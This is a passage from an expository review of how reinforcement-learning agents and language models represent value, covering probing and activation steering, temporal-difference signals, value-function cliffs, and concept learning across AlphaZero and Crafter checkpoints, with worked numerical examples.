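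### Why pushing along the probe direction did little

Luo and colleagues then tried to make the models act on the decoded values. They first edited the activations along the probe's direction to raise the decoded value of the better action, but this had little effect on the models' choices.

The best direction for reading a value can be a bad one for changing it. Suppose a layer has two units. One contains the value v plus some unrelated activity z, and the other contains only z:

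h₁ = v + z, h₂ = z

The probe w = (1, −1) recovers the value exactly, because h₁ − h₂ = v. The smallest edit that raises the decoded value by 1 adds 0.5 to h₁ and subtracts 0.5 from h₂. If later layers choose the action using h₁ + h₂, the edit doesn't affect the choice, because the two changes cancel. When the value really rises by 1, only h₁ changes, so h₁ + h₂ rises by 1 and the choice can change.

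*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the reading direction a "filter" and the direction in which the activations move a "pattern". According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the pattern is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If v and z are independent and each has a variance of 1, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so Σw = (1, 0), the direction in which only h₁ changes. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) showed that the weights of linear classifiers can diverge from a concept's true direction because they also respond to unrelated signals, as the probe's weight on h₂ does here.

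The alternative that Luo and colleagues developed, Natural Value Transport, learns the pattern. It fits a matrix B that predicts the change in activations from the change in values:

Δh ≈ B Δv

To steer the agent, the method multiplies the desired change in value by B and adds the result to the activations. In Grid, Luo and colleagues fitted B to pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one newly seen cell was free or blocked, and took the value changes from the probe's decoded distances. In WebShop, they fitted B to pairs of products on the same page and took the values from the sampled continuations.

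The researchers measured how much more probable the action favoured by the probe became, relative to the alternative, as they strengthened the edit. Natural Value Transport had its most consistent effect in late layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor versions with the learned association scrambled consistently reproduced this pattern. Edits along the probe direction worked in some layers once they were as large as those of Natural Value Transport, so they had originally been weak partly because they were small.

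Finally, Luo and colleagues used the probe to select the target action and Natural Value Transport to steer the model towards it over whole episodes. On 100 test maps, success rose from 14 to 30 percent for the smaller Qwen model, from 59 to 68 percent for the larger one and from 58 to 64 percent for GPT-OSS. Rewards in WebShop also rose for all three. The larger Qwen model gained the most, from 0.358 to 0.452 over 454 episodes, and steering changed 55.1 percent of the decisions evaluated.

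These gains do not prove that the edits changed only value. Marking a cell as blocked changes the network's representation of that cell as well as the value of the moves, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that B may capture both. To separate the two, an analyst could fit B to pairs in which an obstacle changes the values, then test it in states where the goal has moved. The whole-episode results also lack a comparison with random edits, which is needed because many of the agents were stuck in loops and any disturbance might have freed some of them. In Grid, the steered system also replaced moves into known obstacles with valid ones, which may have contributed to the gain if the unsteered runs had no such correction.

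Changing activations along a probe's direction does sometimes change behaviour as expected. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square, linear probes on the agent's activations predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. On new levels, these probes far outperformed probes that read the raw observation.

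Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route and added the probes' weight vectors to the agent's activations to make it plan the long one. The agent took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 percent for random vectors. It pushed a box the long way round in 56 to 81 percent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random vectors. These probes also give more direct evidence about rules than a value probe does, because they predict how the agent's actions will affect the boxes. A planned move may be easier to control than a value because it is closer to the final choice of action.

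Learning a more natural steering direction does not guarantee success either. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests seven ways of choosing one, including the probe's weights and the average difference between successful and unsuccessful answers. None consistently improved success on new questions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) proposes a stricter measure than success, which is the difference between the network's output after an edit and the output it should have if the quantity had really changed by that amount. For an agent, this would mean checking that raising an action's value by 0.1 through an edit has the same effect as a real improvement of 0.1.

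### Temporal-difference signals in language models

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. It learns these features without seeing any values, so an analyst can check whether a single feature tracks value or surprise without fitting a probe to the target. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to Llama 3 70B, a model trained to predict text.

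In Demircan and colleagues' first task, Llama played 30 episodes of a game with two choices per episode, and the prompt recorded the results. The researchers fitted a Q-learning model to Llama's choices and compared that model's temporal-difference errors with the features in each of Llama's 80 layers. The best-matching feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the errors, and its activation jumped at surprising events, including unexpected rewards and transitions after the rules had changed. That correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation in the errors, and some of it may be due to chance, because the search covered a very large number of features.

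The interventions are stronger evidence. Setting this feature to zero made the model score lower and behave less like a Q-learner. Zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer did not make the model behave less like a Q-learner. Forcing the matching feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the correlations with action values and temporal-difference errors in later layers. The feature therefore contributes to how the model learns from rewards in its prompt, but these results don't show that it carries only the temporal-difference error.

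In another task, which had no rewards, the model read a random walk through a network of linked places and predicted the next place. Its features matched the successor representation, the table of expected future visits, better than the one-step transition probabilities, with highest correlations of 0.62 and 0.49, respectively. This matters for the question of rules because an agent that relies on a successor representation adjusts poorly when transitions change. The model must still have had some one-step information, since its predictions became about as accurate as the random walk allowed. Zeroing the feature that best matched the temporal-difference error lowered that accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 percent.

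Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for similar signals in individual hidden units. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the model's activations from before it had written anything. Fewer than 1 percent of the units in a layer were enough for this prediction, and Xu and colleagues call these units value neurons. The average AUC was 0.67, only slightly better than the 0.62 they got from question length. For the smallest of the four models, question length was the better predictor.

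Xu and colleagues set the top 1 percent of value neurons in one layer to zero, which reduced a model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2 percent to between 1.2 and 37.0 percent, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random units had little effect. Zeroing the value neurons also changed factual recall little in the layer where they tested it, so the damage was not completely general. But a model can fail after losing important units whether or not those units represent value. Xu and colleagues warn that the chosen units may overlap with units that have unusually large activations, and they describe the evidence as preliminary.

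They also identified "dopamine neurons", whose activations predict the temporal-difference error after each paragraph of reasoning. When a program used these predictions to choose the best of four candidate continuations at each step, average accuracy across three models was 72.3 percent, compared with 66.1 percent for random choices. The experiment did not test whether the models themselves use these predictions when they write.

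## Explaining sudden jumps within an episode

A value estimate can change suddenly within an episode. Mnih and colleagues plotted an early example from the submarine game Seaquest. Within 30 frames, their Q-learning agent's estimate jumped when an enemy appeared on the left of the screen, peaked when the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell to roughly its original level after the enemy disappeared. The estimate fell because the agent had just received the reward included in it, so that reward no longer lay in the future, and not because anything had gone wrong.

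### Reading the curve

Rearranging the definition of the temporal-difference error shows why the estimate changes from one step to the next:

V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) = δₜ − rₜ + (1 − γ) V(sₜ₊₁)

At each step, the estimate moves by the surprise δ, drops by any reward the agent has just received, and rises slightly because the remaining rewards are one step closer. Suppose the rest of the game is worth 3, γ is 0.99, and the torpedo is certain to hit on the next step for a reward of 1. An accurate estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97 before the hit and 3 after it, so the curve drops by 0.97 even though δ is zero.

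The value curve rises only slightly as a reward gets closer. At γ = 0.99, the value of a certain reward of 1 rises by 0.14 over the last 15 steps before it arrives. If the curve climbs by much more than that while the torpedo is in flight, the predicted chance of a hit must also have risen.

Mnih and colleagues took the curve as a sign that their network could learn how value changes over a fairly complex series of events. One short segment is weak evidence. A network that added a fixed amount to its value estimate for any visible enemy, and a little more for a torpedo close to one, would produce much the same curve. Moving the enemy out of the torpedo's path would distinguish between the two explanations.

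The plot of a Crafter episode by Naderi and colleagues marks each reward, so it is easy to see when the value estimate falls just as the agent collects one. The plot also includes a smoothed curve, which shows slow trends but can hide jumps that last a single step, as the misperceptions in CoinRun did. Plotting the raw temporal-difference errors below the value curve keeps these jumps visible and accounts for the rewards collected.

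### How surprise moves backwards during learning

Where a jump occurs also depends on how long the agent has trained. Suppose an agent always passes through states A, B and C in that order and receives a reward of 1 on leaving C. All estimates start at 0, γ is 1, and each update moves an estimate halfway towards its temporal-difference target.

| Episode | Error at A | Error at B | Error at C | Values of A, B and C afterwards |
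|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125, 0.5, 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.313, 0.688, 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.945, 0.989, 0.999 |

In the first episode, only the reward is surprising. In the second, the agent moves from B, which has a value of 0, to C, which now has a value of 0.5, so part of the surprise comes one step earlier. Each state's value rises towards the next state's value, and the error between them shrinks. By the tenth episode, hardly any error remains, because an agent that always starts in A can predict everything that follows.

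Now suppose that each episode begins in a waiting state. With probability 0.1 the agent moves on to A, and otherwise the episode ends without reward. Once the agent has learned the correct values, waiting is worth 0.1 and A is worth 1. The error is +0.9 when A appears and −0.1 when it doesn't. These errors average zero (0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0), so further training can't remove them. If a bell always rang one step before A, the positive error would move to the bell. The error moves no earlier than the first reliable sign of reward, because nothing before that sign predicts it. The enemy in Seaquest may be such a sign.

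A sign can also be only partly reliable. If the reward follows C in 80 percent of episodes, A is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth 0.08. The appearance of A then causes an error of 0.72, followed at the end by an error of +0.2 if the reward arrives or −0.8 if it doesn't.

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) point out in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* that if value suddenly rises, the earlier states were undervalued to the extent that the rise was predictable. An analyst can test for this by averaging the errors that follow many visits to the states just before a jump. An average near zero means the critic already accounts for the jump. A clearly positive average means the critic undervalues those states, because it is still learning or cannot represent the difference.

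The peak doesn't always travel one state at a time. With λ = 0.8, the setting Naderi and colleagues used for PPO, the first episode would raise all three values at once, to 0.32, 0.4 and 0.5. The errors in the second episode would be 0.08, 0.1 and 0.5, so the peak would shrink at C without first moving to B. The lack of a travelling peak in a PPO agent therefore doesn't show that the critic has failed to learn.

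A travelling peak is not evidence of a world model either, because a table of three numbers can produce one.

### The parallel with dopamine

Neuroscientists have found a similar pattern in dopamine neurons, brain cells that respond to rewards and to signs of reward. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* describes experiments in which these neurons first responded to an unexpected reward, such as a drop of juice, and after training responded instead to the earliest cue that predicted it. If an expected reward fails to arrive, the neurons' activity drops, which resembles a negative temporal-difference error.

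It was harder to establish whether the dopamine response moves gradually through the time between cue and reward, as the errors in the table do. In 2022, Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported a gradual shift, which they described as a "long-sought link" with temporal-difference learning (Medical Xpress, 2022). But in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, the response in mice to a predicted reward shrank within one session, while the response to the odour that predicted it took weeks to grow. Simple temporal-difference models don't easily explain that difference.

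Campbell and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by using light in untrained mice to activate neurons that carry a value-like signal. Dopamine activity rose when the stimulation began and dipped when it ended, much as a temporal-difference error would if the stimulated activity represented value.

*Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) reports that rats searching a changing maze for food had pulses of dopamine when they found new paths, as well as when they received rewards. The value signals at different places changed in two ways. Some changes spread step by step along paths the rats had taken, as in the table. Others appeared throughout the maze, which the paper attributes to inference from an internal model. Revaluation tests are designed to detect this second kind of change. In an artificial agent, it would be much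 better evidence of learned transitions than a peak that travels backwards.

### Diagnosing a jump

To find the cause of a jump, an analyst can split the critic's temporal-difference error into parts. Let V and Q be the true values under the policy, and let e(s) be the critic's error in state s, so that its estimate is V(s) + e(s). Then:

δₜ = [ r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) ] + [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ] + [ γe(s′) − e(s) ]

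The three bracketed terms measure how lucky the environment's response was, the effect of the chosen action, and the change in the critic's error. A simulator that can restore saved states is enough to estimate all three.

Suppose the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.3 in one step with no reward, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. Repeated continuations give a true value of 0.75 before the step and 0.35 after it. The analyst returns to the earlier state, repeats the same action many times with fresh random numbers, and gets an average return of 0.70. Luck accounts for most of the fall, 0.35 − 0.70 = −0.35. The action accounts for 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05, and the change in the critic's error accounts for −0.05 − 0.05 = −0.10.

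The next table describes the result to expect from each of five causes.

| Cause | Example | What the simulator shows |
|---|---|---|
| New information | A diamond comes into view | The true value from the exact saved state barely changes, but the average over earlier states that looked the same was lower |
| Chance event | An enemy appears at random | Repeating the same action gives different results |
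| Unlucky action | The policy samples a step into lava | Repeating the action reproduces the fall, but sampling new actions usually avoids it |
| Misperception | Background scenery resembles an enemy | Returns stay the same, and changing the scenery removes the jump |
| Real cliff | A small push sends the agent into another region | Returns differ sharply between neighbouring states |

New information is the easiest cause of a jump to misdiagnose. As in the Monte Carlo check, a restored state can contain a diamond that the agent can't yet see. The analyst will then wrongly attribute the jump to the critic's error, unless they average over states that looked the same to the agent before the diamond appeared.

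A misperception usually ends when the view changes, and the value estimate then returns to its earlier level. If the estimate stays at its new level, the critic may have been wrong before the jump and right after it. To find out which estimate was wrong, researchers can run continuations of the episode from just before and just after the jump and compare the returns with the estimates.

The difference between a bad action and bad luck also matters in animals. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* found that the dip in dopamine when a reward was missing depended on whether the mouse had made a mistake or the experimenter had withheld the reward. A PPO critic doesn't take the action as an input, so its error mixes the effects of bad actions and bad luck. The analyst has to repeat the action to separate them.

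These tests work best on a random sample of jumps as well as the largest ones. The largest jumps in a long recording are likely to include unusually many critic errors, so they poorly represent what normally moves the estimate.

### When the true value has a cliff

A cliff is a large difference in value between neighbouring states. Crossing one doesn't necessarily cause a jump during an episode. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, the Bellman equation gives V(s) = r + γV(s′) exactly, so the surprise under the true value function is zero at every step. An agent crosses a cliff unexpectedly only if randomness in the environment or the policy takes it across.

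A critic can still create surprises near a cliff, where the true value changes abruptly. Suppose a ball that starts on the left side of a ridge rolls down to a reward of 1, while a ball that starts on the right gets nothing. With γ = 1, the true value for a ball that starts just left of the top is 1 all the way down. A critic that smooths the cliff might output 0.6 at the start and values closer to 1 as the ball moves away from the ridge. The plot would show a series of positive surprises although nothing unexpected had happened.

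Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025), in *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, found many such cliffs in cart-pole, a simple task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Training was unstable, so they removed possible causes one at a time, first replacing targets that contained the network's own estimates with returns from simulated play, then replacing the learned simulator with the task's real equations. Training improved, but even with the real equations, only 28 percent of the training iterations produced a policy that balanced the pole for 5,000 steps from all 1,000 test positions. In one run, the policy succeeded at iteration 18 and collapsed at iteration 19.

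Wissmann and colleagues then trained 100 networks on the same saved targets, each starting from different random weights. The resulting policies varied widely in performance, and the networks' training and validation errors did not predict which policies would work. The team also calculated the action values at 10,000 pole angles, with the cart's position and both speeds fixed at zero. The values at neighbouring angles often differed sharply, even though the simulation was deterministic.

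Even a policy that always pushes left had such discontinuities. One likely cause is that the episode ends at the first step on which the pole has passed a fixed angle. A tiny change in the starting angle can end the episode one step earlier, which removes one step's reward. There is another cause when a policy chooses by comparing two action values, because a tiny change in the state can switch its choice from left to right.

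Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, worked out conditions that rule out true jumps. They treat the policy as part of the environment's dynamics. Suppose the reward changes by at most C per unit of distance between states, and two nearby paths move apart by at most a factor L per step on average. If two states start a distance d apart, their rewards after n steps differ by at most CLⁿd, and discounting shrinks that difference by γⁿ. If γL is below 1, adding up all the steps gives:

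|V(x) − V(x′)| ≤ C d / (1 − γL)

With γ = 0.9 and L = 1.05, the values differ by at most about 18 times Cd. With γ = 0.99 and the same L, γL is above 1 and this sum diverges. Harder and Peitz show that the value function is still continuous if the state space is bounded, but the bound shrinks only as d raised to the power ln(1/γ)/ln L, about 0.21 here. Bringing the two states a thousand times closer only reduces the bound to about a quarter of its size. A continuous value function can therefore look discontinuous on any practical plot, especially when γ is close to 1.

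Harder and Peitz's most extreme example is the system x → 4x(1 − x) with a reward of x. For γ of at least 0.5, its value function is continuous but has no slope anywhere. They proved that adding a little Gaussian noise to the state at every step gives the value function a slope everywhere, provided the reward is bounded and smooth.

In cart-pole, Wissmann and colleagues made the policy choose its action at random 5 percent of the time, which shrank the discontinuities but did not remove them. The agent still had only two possible pushes, so each sequence of pushes kept its own discontinuities, weighted by the probability of that sequence. Gaussian noise, by contrast, spreads the state over a continuous range and averages across the discontinuities.

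An analyst can tell a cliff from a slope by placing the agent at closely spaced positions across the suspected edge and calculating the return from each. If halving the spacing roughly halves the largest difference in return between neighbouring positions, the value function has a slope there. If the difference stays the same, it has a cliff, at least down to that spacing.

### Why networks smooth cliffs

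Standard value networks are continuous functions, so they can only approximate a sudden jump with a steep slope. The cart-pole network had one layer of 64 hidden units, each of which bends the output at no more than one point along a line through the state space. A separate step needs two bends, so the network can represent at most 32 steps along any line. If the true function has more steps than that, the network has to average over them. It may then give the wrong action the higher value, and a few wrong pushes in a row can drop the pole. The auction critic that Kumar and colleagues examined even reversed the order of values across a threshold.

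Smoothing can also help an agent learn. In *CACTO-BIC*, Alboni, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) studied control problems in which a standard optimiser can settle on a poor solution. Starting points on one side of a border lead to a good solution and those on the other side to a worse one, so the value jumps at the border. The critic smooths this jump by underestimating values on the good side and overestimating them on the bad side. Its estimates on the bad side therefore rise towards the good side, and the policy can learn to follow that slope across the border.

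Alboni and colleagues trained a second network to predict the size of the critic's error and started new episodes where the predicted error was largest. In three simulated systems, this gave similar results with 30 to 40 percent as many optimised episodes. An analyst could use the same kind of network to look for cliffs, but in a random environment it would also pick out states with noisy returns but no cliff.

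A curve from a single episode can't establish that the value function has a cliff. *One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) plots a transformer's temporal-difference error as a simulated robot tries to pick up and place an object. The error started near zero and grew to about 10, while the state values reached about 100. The paper attributes this to a highly discontinuous value function. But with its discount factor of γ = 0.9, a value of 100 that lies 40 steps ahead is worth only 100 × 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5 now, close to the 1.52 reported at the start of this task without added noise. Discounting alone could therefore produce a steep rise, and the errors may have grown along with the values. Testing neighbouring states would show whether there is also a cliff.

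### Tracking surprise through training

*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) proposes using temporal-difference errors to show people when a robot is learning. Human teachers often think a robot has learned nothing when its values have changed but its behaviour hasn't. The proposed signal, called Insight, is the mean absolute value of the last five errors.

Hilpert and colleagues tested it on a simulated cleaning robot in an 8-by-8 grid with two patches of dirt. The robot receives 0.5 for cleaning each patch, 1 for reaching the exit and −1 for hitting a vase. It uses Q-learning with a table of 256 states. They ran 300 episodes with each of five random seeds.

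Early in training, the signal rose after each reward or penalty. Once the robot had settled on a fixed route, the peak moved from the exit towards the start, as in the three-state example. Large peaks appeared during the first 2,400 steps, before the rate of reward visibly improved. Later the signal faded almost everywhere except around the vases.

The agent's lasting response to vases seems to reflect incomplete learning, because a large error means that the estimate does not yet fully account for the penalty. Each update corrects only 10 percent of an error, so if we ignore later rewards, an error of 1 is still 0.9⁷ = 0.48 after seven collisions. The table also has separate entries for each direction of approach and each combination of dirt already cleaned, and a robot that avoids vases visits these entries too rarely to finish learning them. Hilpert and colleagues call the response "trauma-like"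 and suggest instead that the agent remembers these collisions more strongly, though they warn against taking the metaphor literally.

The signal can be traced to individual updates because the grid is small, and the results support using it to follow learning in a table. They don't show that it would work as well in a neural network, where an update for one state changes the estimates for others. Random rewards would also keep the signal high after learning had finished. If a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the correct estimate is 0.5 and the size of the error is always 0.5. Hilpert and colleagues did not test whether teachers understand the signal or teach better with it.

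## Following what the value function learns across checkpoints

The Insight signal can show that a robot is learning, but not what it has learned. An analyst can find that out by saving checkpoints during training and applying the same test to each one.

The analyst collects a fixed set of states and uses the critic from every checkpoint to estimate their values. The analyst scores each checkpoint's estimates the same way, for example by how often they match an expected ordering, and plots the scores alongside the agent's success rate at the relevant task, such as the share of episodes in which it collects a diamond.

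If each checkpoint is tested on the states its own policy visits, a change in the score could come from the different states rather than a change in the critic. Testing every checkpoint on the same fixed states avoids this, but if those states come from a skilled agent's episodes, an early critic's estimates may be close to arbitrary because it has hardly trained on anything like them. The correct values also depend on the policy, so the analyst should run each checkpoint's policy from a sample of the fixed states and record the returns.

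### Fitting AlphaZero's value to chess concepts

The classic study of this kind is *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021). AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. The study followed its network over 1 million training steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

The network has two outputs, a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game. A search procedure uses both to look ahead and choose a move. Training pushes the move probabilities towards the moves the search preferred, and the value towards the final result. The value targets are therefore almost free of the network's own estimates, except that in most training games the program resigned if its estimate became very low.

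McGrath and colleagues approximated the value output of each checkpoint with a simple formula:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is a list of concept scores for a position, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and tanh maps the total to a value between −1 and 1. The researchers fitted w and b to 100,000 positions from human games and tested the fit on another 30,000.

In one version, c contained only the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Chess players conventionally count a knight or bishop as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. By this convention, if a pawn's weight were 0.2, a knight's would be 0.6, and an extra knight in an otherwise equal position would give a value of tanh(0.6) = 0.54. The fitted weights settled near the conventional values after 128,000 steps.

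The other version used six scores from the chess engine Stockfish 8, rescaled so that their weights were comparable. Material, the total value of the pieces, had gained weight by step 16,000. King safety, threats and mobility (how many squares the pieces attack) gained weight from step 32,000. Space, which counts safe squares near the centre, gained a little weight later. A score for the balance between types of piece added almost nothing.

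King safety may have gained weight later in training partly because it had started to affect results. Both sides improve together in self-play, and an exposed king does little harm against an opponent who can't attack it. The later gain therefore doesn't establish that the network learned what pieces are worth and then discovered that an exposed king is dangerous.

Games between checkpoints partly support both explanations. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, looked at 100 random games from each of three pairings before seeing the other results. He found that the 16,000-step version lost to the 32,000-step version through bad exchanges of pieces. The 32,000-step version underestimated attacks by the 64,000-step version, which handled king safety better. To separate the explanations, an analyst could play out the fixed positions with each checkpoint and fit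 the same formula to the game results. If king safety predicted the results at 16,000 steps but did not predict the value output, the value network had not yet learned how king safety affected that checkpoint's games.

A weight can also grow only because the network has become more confident. If the value of an extra knight rises from 0.1 to 0.5 for this reason, its weight rises from 0.10 to 0.55, and the other weights may grow in proportion. The ratios between weights are therefore better evidence of a change in the concepts' relative importance. Weight can also shift between correlated concepts, such as piece count and mobility, since a player with more pieces usually has more mobility. Because the formula adds up the concepts before applying tanh, it can't show whether the network gives mobility more weight in some positions than in others.

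### Probing every layer at every checkpoint

McGrath and colleagues also trained linear probes to read chess concepts from each of the network's 20 main layers. They used 93 scores from Stockfish and 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player can capture the opposing queen. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so they added a penalty that pushes most of a probe's weights to zero.

The study used probes that read the raw board and probes that predicted random numbers as controls. A checkpoint from the start of training can serve as a third control, because its network is untrained. The positions and the way the probes were trained stayed the same, so changes in accuracy between checkpoints had to come from the network.

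Early in training, probes predicted Stockfish's overall score poorly. Their accuracy rose substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, probes on layers beyond the tenth explained more than 75 percent of the variation in the score. Many other concepts became easier to predict starting at around 32,000 steps.

The concept most relevant to learning the rules is the threat of mate, which is present when the opponent could checkmate in one move if the player passed. Recognising it requires information about how the opponent's pieces move and what their moves would do. The probes predicted it with high accuracy in the trained network, and accuracy rose from layer to layer. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead even without the search procedure. These probe results are better evidence of learned rules than the weight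 on material, but McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the concept, and that probing cannot establish what causes the network's outputs.

In well-trained networks, the accuracy of linear probes for threats and for the difference in piece counts peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply in later layers. The later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. An analyst who followed only the last layer might wrongly conclude that the network had stopped representing these concepts.

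Some of the probes' errors probably reflected a real difference between Stockfish and AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off in the fully trained network. In all 12 of those where the probe rated White too highly, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish can leave such captures out of its score because its search deals with them separately, whereas AlphaZero's network has to take some account of them.

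### The burst of opening knowledge

For about the first 25,000 steps, AlphaZero's network gave all opening moves roughly equal probability. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, it learned many standard openings. For example, the combined probability of four common replies to White moving the king's pawn two squares rose from 20 to 80 percent. The network's shift to that first move for White took about 10,000 steps, or 1 percent of training.

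McGrath and colleagues suggest that a good opening helps only once the network can roughly estimate what the pieces are worth. The training method makes this plausible, because the search uses the value output to choose moves and the move probabilities are then trained on the search results. The order in which piece values and openings develop during training doesn't prove it on its own.

Probing a second training run gave closely matching results, but the choice of opening moves varied more between runs. In one well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, agents from two of four runs strongly preferred one reply and agents from the other two strongly preferred another, although both replies are about equally good according to chess theory. Agents from separate runs can therefore develop similar internal concepts and still play differently.

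McGrath and colleagues warn that the timing of the burst depends on the training settings. The program that generated the games received a new copy of the network every 1,000 steps, and a different interval would shift the start of the burst. They ruled out one trivial cause, the million positions from random games used at the start of training, because the network had used these up within 250 steps, long before the burst.

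The learning rate is another setting to check. It dropped tenfold at 100,000 steps, shortly before the piece values settled. A lower learning rate makes any network change more slowly, which may partly explain why the piece values settled.

### The Crafter curves

Naderi and colleagues tested their Crafter critic in the same way, using expected orderings on a fixed set of altered states. The agent learned the later achievements over a very long period:

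| Training steps | Collects iron | Makes iron pickaxe | Collects diamond | Eats plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 million | 76.5% | 35.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 1 billion | 93.4% | 74.4% | 14.9% | 3.3% |
| 10 billion | 98.3% | 96.6% | 30.5% | 20.3% |
| 100 billion | 100% | 94.4% | 41.7% | 52.8% |

These percentages seem to come from small samples. Each row is a single training record covering 65,536 steps, or about 70 episodes of the average length in the later test. The diamond figures are consistent with 1 success in 153 episodes, then 18 in 121, 18 in 59 and 15 in 36. With 59 episodes, the 30.5 percent figure has a standard error of 6 percentage points. The larger test of 10,000 episodes at 10 billion steps gave 35.0 percent. The growth from 0.7 to 30.5 percent is clear, but the further rise to 41.7 percent could be partly chance.

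The critic's scores rose as the agent began to succeed at each achievement. At earlier checkpoints the scores were noisy, even though the test used many states. One likely reason is that an untrained critic makes the same arbitrary error in nearly every state, so it can pass or fail almost everywhere by luck. A high score at one early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of learning, and a score that stays high across many checkpoints is stronger evidence.

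### Does understanding come before success?

A critic can hardly learn what a diamond is worth until the agent has mined some. If the agent finds one diamond per 153 episodes, another 100 million training steps would yield roughly 1,500. That may be enough for the critic to learn about diamonds, even though the agent would still find one in fewer than 1 percent of episodes.

The policy could also start to succeed while the critic's estimates are still poor, because PPO's advantages include observed rewards as well as those estimates.

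The two curves could even rise together without any change in what the critic has learned about the rules, because the correct values depend on the agent's skill. Suppose the state without a pickaxe is worth 0.3 because the agent may make one later. At an early checkpoint, an agent that has a pickaxe and faces a diamond mines it only 5 percent of the time, so that state is worth about 0.05. An accurate critic therefore assigns a higher value to the state without the pickaxe and fails the test. Once the agent mines the diamond 95 percent of the time, an accurate critic passes.

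The published curves come from one training run and can't distinguish these possibilities. Better data would include closely spaced checkpoints from several runs, especially between 10 million and 1 billion steps, where diamond collection begins. The success rate should measure how often an agent mines a diamond when it has a pickaxe and is facing one, as in the test. The rate per episode also depends on how often the agent finds a diamond, which may improve much later. The curves should also be unsmoothed. Naderi and colleagues smoothed the success rate, and a running average of past results makes success appear to start later than it did.

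An experiment could separate the critic's learning from the policy's. The analyst would freeze the policy at a checkpoint where it rarely mines diamonds and keep training only the critic. If the critic's response to the diamond and pickaxe together comes to match the measured returns, its knowledge does not depend on further gains in skill. To test whether that knowledge helps the agent succeed, the analyst could train other agents with the pickaxe hidden from the critic but visible to the policy. If they learned to mine diamonds just as quickly, the critic's knowledge would not be necessary for success.

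### Learning in stages without a critic

Some agents learn in distinct stages even without a critic. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained agents with REINFORCE, using only observed returns. The agents learned to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

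The agents typically went through three stages. They first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. They then headed for the top-left corner and collected the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally, they took a shortest path to the cheese. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected return and the best possible return. The researchers could calculate it exactly for every checkpoint, so its plateaus and drops were not sampling noise.

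Elliott and colleagues also estimated the complexity of each policy from the shape of the regret function around the network's weights. In 25 runs with the same settings, average complexity was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Their theory describes an idealised learner that prefers the policy with the lowest total of:

number of episodes × regret + complexity × log(number of episodes)

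The first term grows faster than the second, so the learner prefers a simple, poor policy at first and later switches to a complex, better one. If the first two stages differed in regret by 0.1, for example, the switch would come at about 8,900 episodes. Elliott and colleagues have not proved that ordinary training follows this theory, but the drops in regret and rises in complexity fit what the theory predicts.

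They identified the stages automatically by setting a cutoff for how close a policy had to be to each ideal pattern. Changing the cutoff within a certain range hardly moved the transitions, but the training settings had a much larger effect. Agents with a higher discount factor took longer to reach the second stage, and with some settings agents skipped it.

Elliott and colleagues measured policies and regret, not value estimates, so their results do not show that a critic learns in stages. They do suggest why a critic's estimates might jump. Suppose the cheese is ten steps away, below and to the right of the mouse. An agent in the second stage never reaches it, so the state is worth 0. An agent in the third stage goes straight there, so with γ = 0.98 the state is worth 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.83. An accurate critic's estimate would rise just as sharply, even though the grid's rules had not changed.

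### Changes that only look sudden

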